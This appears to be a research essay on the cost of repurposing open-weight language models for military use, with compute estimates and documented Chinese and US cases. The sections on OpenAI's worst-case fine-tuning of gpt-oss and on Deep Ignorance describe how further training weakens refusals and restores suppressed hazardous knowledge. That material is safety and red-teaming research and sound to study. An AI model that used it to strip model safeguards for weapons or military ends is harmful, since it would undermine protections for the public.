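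The absolute amounts of compute vary as widely as the shares. In 2025 The Decoder, drawing on Epoch AI's work, put typical reasoning training at between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP. NVIDIA used about 140,000 H100-hours, or 10²³ FLOP, for its Llama-Nemotron Ultra model. The sixteen chips in the PLA request would take a year to do the same amount of work. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning took less than 10²⁰ FLOP.

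Researchers disagree on how much compute developers should devote to later training. Experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) suggest that extra pre-training is the better use of a small compute budget, but that reinforcement learning should get a larger share as the budget grows. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), pre-training keeps the largest share, and the best share for reinforcement learning rises at first and then falls. The first result comes from experiments that include models with only 20 million weights, and the second from a simplified mathematical model, so neither is a firm guide to the largest systems.

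Post-training's rising share of training costs does not by itself make it more expensive to repurpose a model, because it reflects what developers pay to build a strong general model. DeepSeek publishes its models after post-training, so an army that downloads one gets the reasoning ability and pays only for what it adds.

### When a purpose shift would itself be a large run

Adaptation takes a lot of compute when the base model lacks an important skill and the developer can train that skill on a huge scale. Programming is the clearest commercial example. Cursor, an American company that makes AI tools for programmers, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) quotes a Cursor employee as saying that about a quarter of the pre-training came from the base model. For Composer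 2.5, built on the same base, Cursor says its own training made up 85% of the total compute. By that figure, the specialisation took more than five times as much compute as the base model.

Cursor had a reason to stress its own contribution, since it had been criticized for launching Composer 2 without naming the Chinese base model. Moonshot confirmed in a public reply, which Willison (2026) reproduces, that Cursor did "continued pretraining & high-compute RL training", but it gave no amounts. Even if the 85% figure is too high, the case shows that adapting an open model can involve a major training run.

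A military purpose shift in the same proportions would be hard to hide. If the base were as large as DeepSeek-V3, the additional training would take about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or roughly a month on 18,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed. A shift that used a tenth of the base model's compute, closer to DeepSeek's own post-training, would need about 320 chips for a month. Those chips would draw a few hundred kilowatts, a small load for a commercial data centre.

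Few military tasks are likely to justify a training run on Cursor's scale. A computer can check whether a program works, so a developer can let a model practise on millions of coding problems. Finding security flaws in software and flying a drone in a good simulator can be checked in a similar way. But no automatic check can establish whether a campaign plan is sound or an intelligence assessment is correct. A model for those tasks would have to learn from a smaller number of human judgements, which limits how much computing is useful.

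Practice on this scale needs preparation as well as chips. DeepSeek created more than 1,800 simulated environments and 85,000 prompts to train V3.2 to use tools. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on V3.2's successor, describes a system that can run hundreds of thousands of isolated test environments at once.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a dividing line between ordinary fine-tuning and retraining in disguise. They start from a published scaling law in which a model's prediction error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. They want to be confident that an improvement is real, which they take to require a fall of 2% in the error. The necessary increase in compute is then

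0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4%, which they round up to 15%. Below that line, they would not count fine-tuning towards a legal threshold. The calculation is useful for finding models that have become more capable in general, but it says nothing about purpose. ChatBIT's fine-tuning would fall below the line by a factor of several thousand.

The table compares these runs with the EU's threshold. The estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro assumes 49 billion active weights and 33 trillion tokens, and is too rough to show whether the model is above or below the threshold.

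| Training | FLOP | Share of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a 13-billion-weight model on 100,000 dialogues | 3.9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.00004% |
| Anything sixteen H100s could do in 30 days | 1.6 × 10²² | 0.16% |
| Reasoning training of Llama-Nemotron Ultra | about 10²³ | 1% |
| Pre-training a 13-billion-weight model on 2 trillion tokens | 1.6 × 10²³ | 1.6% |
| A purpose shift using a tenth of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training compute | 3.3 × 10²³ | 3.3% |
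| Pre-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 97% |
| A purpose shift on DeepSeek-V3 in Composer 2.5's proportions | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 190% |

An observer who could measure only the amount of computing could have trouble telling even a fairly large run that retrains a model for military use from routine maintenance. For example, DeepSeek trained V3.2 on a further 944 billion tokens before post-training to make its model cheaper to run on long texts. By the standard formula, that took about 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP, more than the entire pre-training of the 13-billion-weight Llama 2.

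### Costs that the FLOP count leaves out

The estimate of three hours for ChatBIT assumes that the 100,000 dialogues already existed. If, to take an invented but plausible case, military experts had to spend three minutes checking each one, the work would take 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of one person's working time. Their pay would be thousands of times the cost of the chips.

Developers can replace some of this labour with computing. The US Army team did this for its later model, and generating the question-and-answer pairs took longer than the training. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft, in developing phi-4, used computing equal to about 25% of its pre-training compute to write synthetic text with a stronger model, but calls this an extreme case. DeepSeek trained V4 to judge its own answers against written criteria, and reports that this needed only a small number of human annotations.

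Synthetic text helps less when the base model's training data didn't cover the subject. A general model can turn a published manual into questions because the manual contains the answers, but it can't produce reliable infrared measurements of an aircraft missing from its training data. For a project like the PLA laboratory's, somebody would have to take those measurements or build a simulator that reproduces them. Epoch AI thinks that even OpenAI was short of suitable post-training data, or of the time and computing for experiments, when it developed GPT-5.

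A FLOP count for the final run also leaves out failed attempts. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open model with 32 billion weights, reports about nine days of post-training. The team ran each stage several times with different settings because it had little theory to guide the choice. Testing the intermediate versions used a larger share of the compute than in pre-training, because reasoning models write long answers.

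Across whole companies, experiments cost more than final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of research computing costs at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year. If the same proportions held for an adaptation, its full computing cost would be four to ten times that of the final run. The comparison is loose because these companies were also exploring new methods. Even at ten times the cost of the final run, an adaptation with an $8 final run would cost only $80, but the same multiplier would add a great deal to the cost of one on Cursor's scale.

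Hickey includes military testing and integration in the cost of conversion, and these consist mostly of labour and equipment. A model that identifies targets needs trials with real sensors, in bad weather and against deception, and the armed forces may have to repeat them whenever the weights change. Testing and integration could easily cost more than training, which weakens the claim that the whole conversion is cheap.

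Scaffolding adds no training cost, because nearly all the effort goes into building software around an existing model. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, a programming product that gives Anthropic's Claude model software tools and access to files and databases. The added ability comes from the product's design, so it is not reflected in a count of training FLOP.

The armed forces also need computing power to run the model. Training takes a fixed amount however many people use the result, but Epoch AI points out that running a model takes more as use grows. Each token the model writes takes about two operations per weight, a third as many as training on it. Suppose 10,000 soldiers each ask the 13-billion-weight model ten questions a day and get 500-token answers. Within three days, the answers would use as much computing as the fine-tuning. One chip could still handle the load if the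 questions were spread over the day.

Models that work on long tasks need far more compute. If staff gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro 100,000 tasks a day and it wrote a million tokens for each, it would need more than 1,100 H100s running around the clock at a tenth of their rated speed. At that scale, daily use would be much easier to notice than the fine-tuning that adapted the model for military use.

### Inheriting another model's compute

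A developer who starts from an existing model benefits from the computing that went into it. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training from a copy of the model's weights, while in distillation, the developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". A developer with access to the teacher's inner workings can train the student on the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which contains more information than the single token the teacher writes. Without that access, which outsiders using a hosted model usually lack, the developer has to train the student on the written text alone.

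DistilBERT, a distilled model from before the chatbot era, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer weights and 3% of the compute, according to Epoch AI. A full count of the compute would include training the teacher, generating its outputs, and training the student. Regulators usually count only the student's training, although much of what the student can do comes from the teacher.

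*DeepSeek-V4* describes a way to combine many specialisations in one model. DeepSeek first trained separate expert models from the base model, for subjects such as mathematics and programming. More than ten of these experts then served as teachers for a single student model. The student wrote its own answers and was trained to match, for each token, the probabilities given by the teacher for that subject. A developer could include a military expert model among the teachers, and the military training would then be one small step in a much larger commercial process.

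Outsiders can distil hosted models too. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, the sixteen H100s in the PLA request could train a 32-billion-weight model on all of them in under five days.

Pistillo and Villalobos describe several related techniques. In kickstarting, the student starts by learning from a teacher but can surpass it. Reincarnation applies the same idea to reinforcement learning, using a trained system to speed up the training of a new one. Model expansion enlarges an existing model instead of starting again. They recommend that regulators allow for a compute saving of 20–76% when a developer uses model expansion, and suggest allowing for a saving of up to about tenfold for distillation, kickstarting and reincarnation. These numbers are approximate because they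 come from experiments designed for other purposes.

Large companies also reuse their own base models. SemiAnalysis claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o, and that all the gains over 18 months came from post-training. Epoch AI is less sure that o1 was built on GPT-4o. If SemiAnalysis is right, a foreign government that watched only for new pre-training runs would have missed the computing behind those gains.

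## What experiments show about changing a model after training

A small training run matters to a rival only if it changes what a model can do. Later training can bring out abilities the base model already has, for example by getting it to answer in the terms an army uses, or it can add knowledge and skills the base model lacks. A government that has tested the base model knows roughly what an army could get it to do, unless later training can add a great deal.

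To separate the two effects, researchers need to test the same base model before and after the training, and give the original good instructions and the relevant documents. Other comparisons can mislead, as the US Army's results show. Its fine-tuned model beat Mistral's general model of the same size on officers' questions, but a newer Llama model with no Army training beat both.

### A military model compared with GPT-5

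EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds models to run on soldiers' own computers, further trained gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million question-and-answer pairs made from military documents and websites. OpenAI had released gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model with about 20 billion weights, in August 2025. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes the training and compares the resulting model with GPT-5, one of the strongest hosted models at the time.

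Language models did most of the data preparation. One summarised each document, another used the summary and a passage to write questions with answers, and a third checked each pair and kept, corrected or discarded it. The researchers did more than 40 training runs and trained the model they chose on ten passes through the data. They don't state how much computing this took. If each pair averaged 500 tokens, the final run came to 8 billion tokens, and the sixteen H100s that the PLA laboratory asked for could have finished it in under two days.

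Both GPT-5 and gpt-oss let users choose how long the model reasons before it answers. The researchers tested low, medium and high effort on four sets of military questions.

| Questions about | Number | EdgeRunner's errors compared with GPT-5's, both at medium effort | Statistically clear differences at any effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry and other combat arms | 180 | 27% fewer | EdgeRunner better at high |
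| Combat medicine | 446 | 32% more | GPT-5 better at high |
| Cyber operations | 142 | 39% more | None |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | 5% fewer | GPT-5 better at low, EdgeRunner better at medium and high |

FitzGerald and colleagues call this parity with GPT-5. Of the twelve comparisons, three clearly favoured their model, two clearly favoured GPT-5, and seven showed no clear difference. But a test with 142 questions can easily miss a real difference. For example, on the cyber questions at medium effort, they counted a 39% gap as a tie because the margin of uncertainty was larger than the gap.

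EdgeRunner also wrote the tests. A former Army cyber expert wrote the cyber questions without AI help. AI helped write the other three sets, and three Army officers checked them. Those three sets came from the same kind of automated process as the training data, although the researchers changed the instructions and removed overlapping items. A language model graded the answers against reference answers. A model trained on more than a million similar answers might earn better marks partly because it writes in the same style as the reference answers. EdgeRunner keeps the questions secret for national security reasons, but US military personnel and civil servants can ask to audit them.

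A more serious problem is that the researchers give no military scores for gpt-oss-20b before its military training, so we can't tell whether the fine-tuning closed a large gap with GPT-5 or whether there was hardly any gap to begin with. In their other runs, a version that had gone through the data once made 1.6% more errors on general military knowledge than the final model, and a version that had gone through it eight times made 3.3% more. Both differences are close to the measurement error. Either one pass taught the model nearly everything it was going to learn, or the base model already had most of the knowledge.

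The researchers found no clear loss after training in 17 of 18 comparisons on general tests, such as school mathematics and difficult science questions. But careless training could do real damage. Making the adjustments to the weights ten times larger in an otherwise similar run raised excess errors on general military knowledge, relative to the final model, from 13% to 128%. Adding worked examples of reasoning written by a larger model also made the results worse. Much of a fine-tuned model's performance therefore depends on preserving abilities from its earlier training.

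The questions mostly ask for facts and procedures, such as how a combat medic should prevent disease in the field. EdgeRunner's product can search manuals for these, but in the tests the models answered without searching. An unmodified gpt-oss-20b with a search function might have done as well as the fine-tuned version. Either version can run offline, and the base model writes 23 tokens a second on a MacBook Air, so a cloud company would have no record of such local use.

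### How much a small adapter can hold

How much new information a model can absorb depends partly on how many weights the developer trains, and LoRA trains very few. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025) compares it with full fine-tuning on a range of Llama and Qwen models. The company varied r, which sets the size of the added matrices, from 1 to 512, and looked for the best learning rate in each case.

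With small and medium-sized collections of instructions or reasoning examples, LoRA learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning and reached the same final error. It did worse than full fine-tuning when the data held more information than the added weights could store. It also did worse when the company added weights only to the attention layers, which relate the tokens in a text to one another. Adding weights only to the other main layers, which hold most of the network's weights, worked about as well as adding them to both. Baseten (2025), which sells AI computing services, found a similar pattern on a clinical note-writing task. With 30,000 examples, LoRA kept up with full fine-tuning when r was 8 or more, but did worse when r was 1 or 4.

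The storage limit allows a rough calculation for military text. Thinking Machines cites earlier research in which networks stored about two bits of information per weight, and puts the information in typical training text at around one bit per token. For the US Army's collection of doctrine, this gives

80 million tokens × 1 bit per token ÷ 2 bits per weight = 40 million weights

LoRA with r = 16 adds about 44 million weights to the eight-billion-weight Llama 3.1, and these fit in a file of less than 90 megabytes. That file could in principle hold everything in the collection that the base model could not already predict. Training requires less space than this, since a model can answer questions without memorising every sentence. However, having enough space doesn't guarantee that the training will succeed.

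Reinforcement learning needs far fewer added weights. In the method that Thinking Machines tested, the model receives one score at the end of each attempt, which conveys about one bit. An experiment with 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each therefore supplied about 320,000 bits. LoRA matched full fine-tuning even with r = 1, which adds about three million weights.

By the same estimate, all of the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero supplied about 5.3 million bits of information, less than one megabyte, although it used about a fifth as much computing as the base model's pre-training. That is too little to teach a model a catalogue of radar signatures, but reinforcement learning can still change how the model uses what it has learned, for example by rewarding it for checking its work and abandoning a wrong approach. Other kinds of reinforcement learning might extract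 more information from each attempt. But the example shows that the amount of computing in a training run is a poor measure of how much new information the model receives. A run that uses a lot of computing may mainly bring out existing abilities, while a much smaller run on new documents may add facts.

Thinking Machines has a stake in these results because it wants to make fine-tuning widely accessible. Its supervised experiments also measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they did a job. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods change a model's weights in structurally different ways. Two models that score equally on the task they were trained for may therefore behave differently on other tasks, so an army would have to test them on those too.

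LoRA also makes it easier to adapt a model to a new purpose and to switch between purposes. Full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many chips as running the same model, whereas LoRA needs only slightly more. An organisation with enough chips to run a model therefore has nearly enough to adapt it with LoRA. One server can also keep a single base model in memory with many adapters and apply a different one to each request, so the same chips could serve a civilian customer and a military one within the same second.

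### What a million-dollar adaptation added

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models, OpenAI tested how dangerous further training could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to try to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an adversary with skilled staff, specialised data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

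In biology, the researchers trained the model with specialist questions and a web browser, and its scores rose substantially on many tests. The rise came partly from greater skill and partly from greater willingness to answer, since further training can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. On one test, much of the improvement reflected knowledge the model already had, because the released version had scored zero by declining to answer.

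The final model beat o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models, by one point on one of the company's biology tests and did worse on the others. The two models performed about equally on tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. The final model was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had created training data for that skill.

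The cybersecurity results were weaker. The model trained on 264 hacking puzzles like those in student and amateur competitions. It improved slightly on professional-level puzzles, but by less than the margin of error. The researchers also tested it on simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to find its way around and carry out a long chain of steps. Every model they tried, including o3, scored zero on these tests unless it received hints.

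The model mostly failed for reasons that had little to do with hacking, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools, guessing an answer too early or giving up on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that hacking practice didn't fix these faults, because OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to work through long tasks. The released model had also never refused a request in these tests, so making it more willing to comply could not uncover any hidden skill.

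The researchers also tried training the model on a stronger model's successful solutions and having it choose among several possible next steps, but these techniques added at most four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to succeed on 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws on a private machine, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live network would probably attract attention.

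OpenAI's safety advisory group reviewed the work and concluded that the adapted model did not reach "High" capability in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, "High" means a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

The company was judging whether its own product was safe to release, so it had a reason to welcome a low risk estimate, although it published much of the evidence. Wallace and colleagues say they may have underestimated the danger because their training data were limited, their scaffolding was simple, and they did not try adding a large amount of new pre-training. They also could not give rival open models the same treatment, so the comparison overstates how capable gpt-oss is relative to them.

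The result applies to one base model in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach the "High" level if progress continued. Training on the same 264 puzzles might improve a later base model much more if that model manages its time and tools well, because the general faults that held gpt-oss back would not hide the later model's hacking skill.

### Knowledge missing from the base model

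Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, and the UK AI Security Institute tested more directly whether later training can supply what pre-training left out (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, *Deep Ignorance*, 2025). They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first removed text on weapons-related biology. The strictest filter removed 8–9% of the documents. The models trained on the remaining text did about as well as the others on general tests, but much worse on questions about the missing subject.

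The team then tried to teach the filtered models the subject by training each one on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, which took about 17 hours on two chips. The models substantially resisted this training. When the team instead suppressed the same knowledge in an unfiltered model after pre-training, less than a tenth as much training restored it, because suppressed knowledge is still in the weights and doesn't have to be taught from the beginning.

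O'Brien and colleagues connect this to a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning seldom changes a model's capabilities and usually adds only a thin "wrapper" around them. On that view, a short round of military fine-tuning works best when the base model has already learned something close to what the army wants.

The experiment doesn't rule out that later training could fill such a gap. The new text was about 1/1,800 the size of the pre-training data, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to train for that long could continue at little extra cost. They expect good data to be a greater obstacle than computing power, and note that the set of harmless biology questions and documents they used had cost its creators more than $200,000. They also used models that were small and weak by the standards of the time, and tested them mainly with multiple-choice questions.

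Before the training tested in OpenAI's study, the company had roughly halved the amount of some biology-related text in gpt-oss's pre-training data. Yet after similar later training, gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose data had not been reduced in this way. Much of what a model needs to learn about a subject may be repeated across its training data, so removing half of the text need not remove half of the knowledge. The models and tests in the two studies differ too much to show how thorough a filter would have to be.

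The same reasoning casts some doubt on EdgeRunner's explanation of its success. FitzGerald and colleagues describe their fine-tuning as injecting knowledge, but the US armed forces publish many of their manuals online, so gpt-oss was probably pre-trained on some of them or on commentary about them. The fine-tuning could instead have made facts the model had already learned easier to retrieve. The same amount of training might work less well for an army whose doctrine is unpublished or written in a language that the base model handles badly.

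If the knowledge a model lacks exists as text, a simple workaround is to supply that text when the model is used. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and tested the models with and without the summaries. The filtered models did well when given the summaries, even though they had not learned the subject. An army can likewise attach a search function to a commercial model so that it can use secret documents without the documents entering its weights.

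Search can supply facts more easily than skills. The filtered models could use the text they were given because they had already learned to read scientific English and pick out the relevant sentence. Reading a manual on network attacks would not have taught gpt-oss to manage its time.

O'Brien and colleagues also distinguish knowledge from a model's tendencies, such as being rude or going along with a harmful request. Other researchers had filtered toxic text out of pre-training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn precise facts from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency requires no precise knowledge and can emerge without such documents. If so, a developer who wants to keep a model out of military use might be able to withhold particular facts from it, but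 is unlikely to be able to build in a lasting reluctance.

### Gains without changing the weights

Researchers were already measuring such gains in 2023, when the best-known models were much weaker. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed published results on prompts, tools, scaffolding, ways of choosing among answers, and fine-tuning on better data. To compare them, they calculated a compute-equivalent gain:

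gain = C′ / C

C is the training compute of the original model, and C′ is the compute that a model without the improvement would have needed to match the improved model's score. A gain of 5 means the improvement raised the score on that test as much as training with five times the compute would have.

Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. One team fine-tuned a model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, using about 0.1% of its pre-training compute. On tests of facts and mathematics, the model beat GPT-3, which had been trained with about twenty times as much compute. Showing a model a few solved examples in the prompt had a gain of more than 26 on one set of language tests and required no training.

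The largest gain in the review suggests that a model can improve enormously on one measure without a comparable increase in its underlying ability. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a model fine-tuned on human examples and preferences, had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions but none on many other language tests. A little training was enough to get the base model to follow instructions.

Davidson and colleagues did no experiments of their own, and most of their figures are lower bounds for particular tests. They found that many techniques worked only on models above a certain size. Some techniques shifted computing from training to use. One system in which copies of a model divided up a programming problem needed about 80 times as much computing per answer. An army that relied on such methods could skip the training run but would need more chips to run the model.

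Two measurements in 2026 used ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games on a two-dimensional grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by making moves. Scores depend on how many levels the player completes and how few moves it takes compared with people. The scaffolding for the test is a program called a harness, which shows the grid to the model and passes the model's moves to the game.

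OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributes some of the company's poor results to the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game again from brief notes and a record of its moves. When the record grew too long, the harness deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarises a long history so that the model can continue. In the company's own test on the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with no change to the model's weights, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

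ARC Prize, the organisation behind the games, then tested OpenAI's next flagship model under both conditions. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it reports that the model's best scores in September 2026 were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the visible notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction.

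The best scores also come from different amounts of reasoning. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. With reasoning effort set to none, it scored 35.2% and 96.7%. Switching to the Provider Adapter therefore raised the score more than any increase in reasoning effort did. It also cost less: about $19,000 for the 99.9% run, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run, because the model did not have to keep repeating its work.

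News coverage widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the two scores came from different harnesses, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. With the Standard harness, which was used for Sol's score, Astra scored 62.7%. Using the same harness for both models therefore reduces the gap from about 92 points to about 55.

Retaining memory seems to have helped the better model more. Similar features raised Sol to 38.3% on the public games and Astra to nearly 100% on a set that ARC Prize keeps partly private. The comparison is only suggestive because the two sets of games differ, but it fits the 2023 finding that many techniques help only when the base model is good enough to use them.

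We can infer little about Astra's military value from these scores. The games always respond to the same move in the same way, and each has a definite goal. ARC Prize says they do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. An opponent in war changes tactics, hides information and plants false signals, and a commander can't safely try moves to see what they do. The games also deliberately avoid specialist knowledge, which military work often requires, so a model could master every game and still misread a radar image or propose a plan that needs more fuel than is available.

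How the harness produced the gain is more relevant than the score, because a staff planning tool or a system that searches networks for flaws also has to remember what it has tried over hundreds of steps. An organisation could make that improvement with software alone. Given a different harness that let it run code, Astra wrote its own tools for some games, including programs to find a route through a maze and predict the movements of patrols. If models can build part of their own scaffolding, adapting them may also take less human effort.

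### Which purposes need a better base model

Commercial AI models need only adaptation to do much of an armed force's office work. Summarising reports, translating, answering questions about doctrine and drafting routine documents all use abilities that commercial customers also pay for. A search function can supply the relevant manuals, and fine-tuning can help with jargon and fixed formats. A government that tested a rival's base model with suitable documents would learn most of what an adapted version could do in this work, but not whether anyone had adapted it.

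Secret information doesn't always require a different base model. If the information is text, the army can give it to a general model as input. Sensor data such as infrared measurements requires further training, and how much depends on how closely it resembles the base model's training data. The studies of EdgeRunner, gpt-oss and filtered data all tested language models, so they give little guidance on sensor data.

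EdgeRunner is also experimenting with pre-training on its own large collection of military text, which suggests that it sees limits to what fine-tuning can do. A model trained that way would have a military purpose from the start, so it would not count as a purpose shift. But training a small one might attract no more attention than a fine-tuning run.

Adaptation fell short most clearly on long, independent operations. In August 2025, OpenAI had expert staff and a seven-figure computing budget but could not get gpt-oss to break into a simulated network without hints. To get this ability from the same base model, an army would have had to improve the model's general skill at long tasks, probably with much more training and many more practice environments. Cursor's work on programming shows that such an effort can use more compute than training the base model did.

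It may be cheaper for an army to wait for a better base model. Astra's improvement over Sol under the Standard harness came from a company developing a general product, and other developers are pursuing similar gains for commercial reasons. An army that keeps its documents, training examples and software can reuse them with each new model it is able to adapt. If one year's base model fails at a task, the next may then need only a few days of fine-tuning to do it.

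## Documented cases of commercial models adapted for armed forces

Armed forces in China and the United States have been adapting commercial language models since at least 2023. The public evidence, which varies in strength, comes from research papers, patent applications, purchase notices, company publicity, officials' remarks and documents released in a lawsuit. Some of the models are in daily use, but a patent application does not show that anyone has built the system, and a purchase notice shows only what a military unit wanted.

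### ChatBIT and other military uses of Llama

*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, Reuters, 1 November 2024) describes a June 2024 paper by six Chinese researchers from two civilian universities and the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-13B on 100,000 military dialogues to make ChatBIT, which was meant to process intelligence and supply information for operational decisions. They hoped to extend it to strategic planning and simulation training.

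Pomfret and Pang name Llama 2 as the base model but give the release date of the first Llama. Meta released the first Llama in February 2023 and Llama 2 that July, so the base model was either 16 or 11 months old when the paper appeared.

According to Pomfret and Pang, ChatBIT beat some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but the researchers did not explain how they defined performance. According to China Brief, the comparison was with Vicuna-13B, another chatbot built on Llama, and used the BLEU and ROUGE tests. Both tests score an answer by how many words and phrases it shares with a reference answer. A model trained on military dialogues would use more of the expected phrases even if the training added no knowledge. The 90% figure is a claim about Vicuna's general ability and does not measure ChatBIT.

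China Brief also describes a sample question about the US Army Research Laboratory, which ChatBIT answered fully and correctly and Vicuna got wrong. Because both models started from Llama, the comparison provides some evidence about the later training. But Llama was trained on little Chinese text, so if the questions were in Chinese, ChatBIT may have done better partly because it handled Chinese better.

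Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 dialogues "a drop in the ocean" and questioned what they could have added to the model's capabilities. Meta had an interest in downplaying the case, but her doubt is consistent with experiments on small fine-tuning runs.

Nobody outside the project has shown that the PLA uses ChatBIT. The researchers did not say whether it had entered service, and neither they nor China's defence ministry replied to Reuters.

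Meta told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised, but Meta had few ways to enforce its licence's ban on military use. Six weeks later, the same military research centre applied for a patent on fine-tuning a general model to write Chinese news briefs from English websites. The application mentions Llama as one of the models the method could use, and its first listed inventor is Geng Guotong, one of the researchers who developed ChatBIT.

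Other researchers have tried Llama in roles closer to combat. A team at AVIC, China's state aircraft maker, combined Llama 2 with reinforcement learning agents in an air combat simulation. Llama chose the overall settings for jamming an enemy radar, and the agents adjusted the jamming from moment to moment. China Brief reports that this raised the simulation's reward score by about 25–31%. The researchers defined that score themselves, so the gain might not carry over to a real radar. Researchers at an institute of NORINCO, a state arms manufacturer, explored using Llama 2 to make decisions for computer-controlled forces in military simulations. Both papers date from 2024, a little over a year after Llama 2's release.

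### Designs and products from China's defence industry

Haver (2025) wrote *Artificial Eyes* for Recorded Future, an American company that sells intelligence about security threats. She searched PLA publications, patent applications, purchase records and company websites for similar projects, and concluded that the PLA and its suppliers had very likely adapted both Chinese and foreign models for intelligence work.

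The most detailed design comes from another NORINCO institute, which applied for a patent in late 2024 and received it in May 2025. The institute would start from a military model based on ChatGLM, a family of open models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. It would build nine datasets from public information, reports from human agents, intercepted signals, maps and satellite images, and technical data on weapons. Military specialists would check the fine-tuning examples. The fine-tuning would change only a small share of the weights, as LoRA does.

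The institute would also give the model a searchable store of intelligence, updated in real time, to supply recent facts with each request, and ready-made prompts that assign it a role such as tactical analyst. The store addresses a weakness that PLA Daily, the army's official newspaper, had pointed out in August 2024, which is that a model can't replace up-to-date intelligence because it can draw only on its training data.

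Suitable data may be harder to obtain than computing power. In 2023 researchers at the Academy of Military Science listed obstacles to using language models for intelligence on defence technology, including a shortage of specialised text and the difficulty of training on state secrets.

Several other patent applications mention foreign models. The PLA's National University of Defense Technology proposed using small versions of Llama to organise the processing of satellite images. The Academy's War Research Institute discussed fine-tuning through OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo interface to help turn political and economic news into a database of events. OpenAI hosts GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it could have seen the training examples if the institute went ahead, though it would not necessarily have known who sent them.

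Two Chinese suppliers claim to have military products based on commercial models. One is DataExa, whose reported clients include the PLA's army and navy. It wrote in October 2023 that it had developed its Tianji military model on a platform that included ChatGLM, Llama and BLOOM, an open model from an international research project. A company video the next month showed ChatGLM running Tianji's intelligence chatbot. The first ChatGLM chatbot had come out that March. DataExa claims more than 70 military uses for Tianji, including coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles.

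TRS, a data company, says it adopted a DeepSeek model in April 2024 as the base for its Tuotian model. It then derived nine specialised models, one of them for analysing public information. The company's annual report suggests that buyers of the public-information model include the PLA's National Defense University and its National University of Defense Technology. In March 2025, less than two months after DeepSeek released R1, TRS announced a model that appears to use R1 to simulate crises and help plan joint operations.

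TRS's annual report is better evidence than an advertisement because it identifies customers, but it is still the seller's account. Haver did not check either company's technical claims, and she warns that sellers have a reason to exaggerate.

### What the PLA has asked to buy

Haver found hundreds of likely references to generative AI in the purchase records of the PLA and China's defence industry, mostly from late 2023 onwards. Only three records showed likely purchases, or attempted purchases, for intelligence work. Another 15 were too vague to judge.

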